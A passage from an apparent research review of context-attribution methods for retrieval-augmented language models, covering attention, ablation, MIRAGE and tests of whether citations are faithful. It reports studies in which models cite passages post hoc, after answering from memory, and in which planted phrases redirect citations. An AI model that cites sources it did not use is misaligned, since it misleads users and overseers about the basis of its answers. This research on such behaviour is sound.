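After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the answer's probability, shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. One would expect this if the model's memory made the context less necessary. But Trinh and colleagues fitted ContextCite to log-probabilities instead of logits, so part of the fall in its scores could come from the same compression as in the famous bridge example.

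TokenShapley's stability doesn't show that it tracks what the model read, because it relies on similarity between hidden states and its rankings changed about as much as ContextCite's. Attention scores also come from the model's internal computation, so they might be similarly stable, but this is untested.

### Telling known segments from new ones

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate known segments from new ones, reasoning that removing a known segment should matter less. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, they labelled a segment as new if it received at least one sixth of the total positive score, an equal share, and as known otherwise. The best result for any method was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, no cutoff did much better than chance.

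This result is less damaging than it seems. The test kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model didn't. The fine-tuned model doesn't need the new segments for those questions either, so there is little reason to expect that removing them would have a larger effect. The labels also record which collection a segment came from, not whether the model used it. A better test would use questions that need one known fact and one new fact. Removing the passage with the new fact should then make the answer much less likely.

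### Do the usual measures favour removal methods?

Trinh and colleagues say that the usual measures favour methods that use the same kind of removal as the measure. By their account, the top-1 drop favours leave-one-out (LOO) methods such as AttriBoT, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) favours ContextCite.

Their results partly fit this argument. On TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, ContextCite had the highest LDS with all three models, and AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop with both Qwen models. But with Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had a larger top-1 drop than AttriBoT on all three datasets (64.2 versus 38.9 on TyDi QA). No method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact LOO on the same answers, so either AttriBoT's approximations reduced its top-1 drop or the two methods weren't tested under the same conditions.

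As an alternative, Trinh and colleagues measure whether the $k$ highest-scoring segments help the original model answer correctly:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{Removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top-}k}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

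Here Acc is accuracy with the given context, and the combined score is the square root of the product of the two ratios. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons, but it scores a piece by showing it alone and by removing it, the same two operations that the ratios use. The alternative therefore has the same kind of bias as the measures it is meant to supplement. It may also be noisy. For three methods on Llama-3-8B, every ratio is a multiple of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that the context improved accuracy only slightly and that small changes could reorder the methods.

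The criticism is fair, but this bias can't explain the good results of average attention, which doesn't use removals at all.

### Checking whether the answer depends on the context

Another approach is to find out which words of the answer depend on the context before looking for their sources. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with a method called MIRAGE. It has three steps:

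1. For each answer token $y_i$, compare the model's predictions with and without the whole context, keeping the earlier answer tokens fixed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

$$m_i = \text{KL}\left(P^i_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}\right)$$

2. Keep the tokens with large values of $m_i$. For each one, find the token $y'_i$ that the model would have written without the context, and score every context token $c_j$ by how strongly it affects the choice between the two:

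$$a_{ij} = \left\| \nabla_{c_j}\left( p(y_i) - p(y'_i) \right) \right\|$$

3. Keep the context tokens with the highest scores, such as the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them.

In one example, the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. The retrieved document described using the code only to stop an alarm that has already gone off. The model cited this document as support, and a separate model trained to judge whether one text implies another also accepted it, but MIRAGE produced no citation for the claim.

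On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators about which documents supported the answer in 86.7% of cases with a threshold tuned on annotated examples, and in 83.4% without one. An 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether one text implies another agreed with the annotators in 84.2% of cases, using machine translation.

MIRAGE's first step is an ablation that removes the entire context. When the model already knows the answer, this step should show little dependence on the context, and the method should cite nothing. This protects against false positives, but the method can't recover a passage that the model read and didn't need. The version without tuning, however, selects tokens whose $m_i$ exceeds the answer's average by one standard deviation, so it will often select a few tokens even when the whole answer came from memory.

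The same check could help with AT2, whose scores may be high even when a model answers from memory. One extra run without the context would identify the words that depend on it, and AT2 could then rank the passages for those words only. Qi and colleagues note that other attribution methods, including attention rollout, could replace the gradients in the second step.

### Citations added after the fact

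Many RAG systems ask the model to cite its sources as it writes. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue that a citation can be correct without reflecting how the model produced the answer. For example, the model may answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. Citations therefore may not settle disagreements between attention and ablation about which passages the model used.

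To test for this, they had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, answer Natural Questions with citations. They copied a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens, into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it and ran the model again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, 57% cited the altered passage if the model had originally judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 12% did if it was a random passage.

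Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. Adding four words to an uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, and for 2.9% to 14.8% on three other datasets.

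As a control, they also measured how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words. This rate is zero by design for uncited passages, but 100% for passages the answer already cited elsewhere, if any citation of the passage counts. The raw rates of 79% to 90% for already-cited passages were therefore meaningless, although counting only citations for the planted claim still gave 10.6% to 19.7%.

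This test shows that copied wording can attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory, because the original passage was still in the prompt and may have led to the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions when it cites a passage that now contains the claim's words.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides to cite. Van Dort and Heuss ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied individual internal states from one run to the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write the opening bracket of a citation than a full stop.

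The decision to cite depended on many attention heads and feed-forward layers. Early layers seemed to detect that the same entity, such as Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question, and later layers used this signal. Replacing the output of one head in layer 15 with its output from the irrelevant run removed over 60% of the preference for citing. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of the important components by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers.

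The model's internal state at the answer token was not among the most decisive influences on citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may be partly separate from producing the answer, but they didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't measure the overlap between the two. Their design also makes entity matching easy to find, because the irrelevant document was about a different entity. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether the model cites based on the name alone.

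A model's citations are therefore not reliable enough to decide between attention and ablation when they disagree. They could also distort attention scores, because attention from citation markers in the answer may reflect entity matching more than the answer's source. Leaving the markers out of the average would be safer.

### The same facts before and after learning

To find out which reading is right, researchers would need to compute attention and ablation scores for the same facts before and after the model learns them. The facts should be invented, such as the opening dates of fictional bridges, so that the model can't know them at first. Each prompt should include several passages, only one of which states the fact. The researchers would fine-tune the model on half of the facts, without the passages in the prompt, and confirm that it can recall those facts but not the other half.

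For every question, researchers would record average attention, AT2 scores and LOO effects in both versions of the model, using the same answer and passages. They should measure LOO effects in both logits and log-probabilities. They should also score the fine-tuned version with both the original AT2 head weights and newly fitted ones, in case fine-tuning changes which heads matter.

The facts the model didn't learn are an essential control. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports earlier evidence that fine-tuning on answers a model already knows makes it rely more on memory in general. If attention to the passages fell equally for learned and unlearned facts, the cause would be this general change, not knowledge of the particular facts.

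If both attention and LOO effects fell only for the learned facts, attention would be tracking the model's need for the passage. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) relies on a similar assumption when it uses attention to select training examples that depend on their context. If LOO effects fell but attention didn't, both explanations would remain possible, and the researchers would need to change the date in the passage instead of deleting it. If the model switched to the new date, it had probably been reading the passage all along. If it kept the learned date despite high attention, that would support the false-positive explanation.

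Changing the date creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, which could alter how the model answers. The researchers could also apply Brink and colleagues' probe to the unaltered prompts, after checking that it still works on the fine-tuned model. If the probe classified the answers as coming from the context for the same questions on which the model followed the changed date, there would be much stronger evidence that the model read a passage that ablation had missed.
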